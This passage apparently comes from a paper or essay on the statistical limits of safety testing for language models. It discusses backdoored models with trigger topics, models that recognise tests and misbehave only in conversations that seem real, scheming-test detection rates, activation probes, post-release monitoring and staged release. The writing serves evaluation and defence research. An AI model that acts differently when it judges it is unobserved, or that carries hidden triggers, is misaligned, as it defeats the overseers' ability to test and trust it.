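A critic could reply that these theorems have little bearing on the models people use, because training doesn't normally scatter failures at random. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes also misbehaved when users mentioned fishing trips or the maritime industry, so an evaluator who found one trigger could have looked for others on related topics. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues work as well as they do because the risk in their tests rises fairly smoothly from one query to the next. For failures like these, adaptive probing does better than in the worst case.

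The reply is weaker for a model that can recognise tests. If such a model misbehaved only when a conversation seemed real, ordinary use would trigger the misbehaviour without a secret key. In the comparison described earlier, the classifier classed about one in 10,000 scheming tests as real, against 95% of real conversations. With those rates as ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.95, and with 1,000 such tests, Srivastava's passive bound is about 21 percentage points when L is 1.

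Even this model would be easier to catch than the cryptographic one, because the evaluator knows roughly what the trigger is and can make her tests more realistic. In replayed conversations, which the classifier labelled real about as often as it did real ones, ε is nearly as large as δ and the passive bound nearly vanishes. But evaluators still rely on invented scenarios for dangerous situations that rarely occur in recorded conversations. A clean result on those scenarios is informative only to the extent that there is reason to think the model took the scenario for real or would have behaved the same either way.

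### Evidence from outside the tests

One place to look for such reasons is inside the model. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and tries to detect a condition, such as the model treating a conversation as real. If it correctly detects the condition in a share α₁ of the cases where it holds, correctly reports its absence in a share α₀ of the others and flags a share q of all conversations, the true share is

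(q − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

For a probe that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the condition holds, and that flags 26% of conversations, this gives an estimate that the condition holds in 20% of them. If the condition held in one conversation in 1,000, the same probe would flag 10.08%, compared with 10% if it never held. An evaluator would have to know the probe's error rate extremely precisely to tell the difference. So probes are most useful for conditions that are common in real use and rare in tests, if the evaluator can run the probes on real conversations. Somebody also has to know what to look for and have enough examples to measure α₀ and α₁.

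Training records can narrow down what to look for, as with the fish recipes. Records of who could alter the data or the weights are also evidence about whether anyone could have planted a secret trigger, which no amount of questioning the model can settle.

Measurement after release covers many more conversations than testing does. Tests would probably all miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, but it would occur within a day on a large service. Monitoring can also give some warning before the first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among recent queries and forecasting how much longer the service can run at low risk. Because the queries come from current users, the forecast is less affected by changes in what people ask.

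A developer can limit the damage by releasing a model in stages. If the company first gives its new chatbot to a few clinics and 30,000 conversations pass without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is one in 10,000, as long as someone would have noticed a failure and the other clinics' patients ask similar things. But a staged release still exposes real patients to whatever the tests missed. That may be acceptable when a pharmacist can correct a bad answer the next day, but not when a single failure would do irreversible harm.
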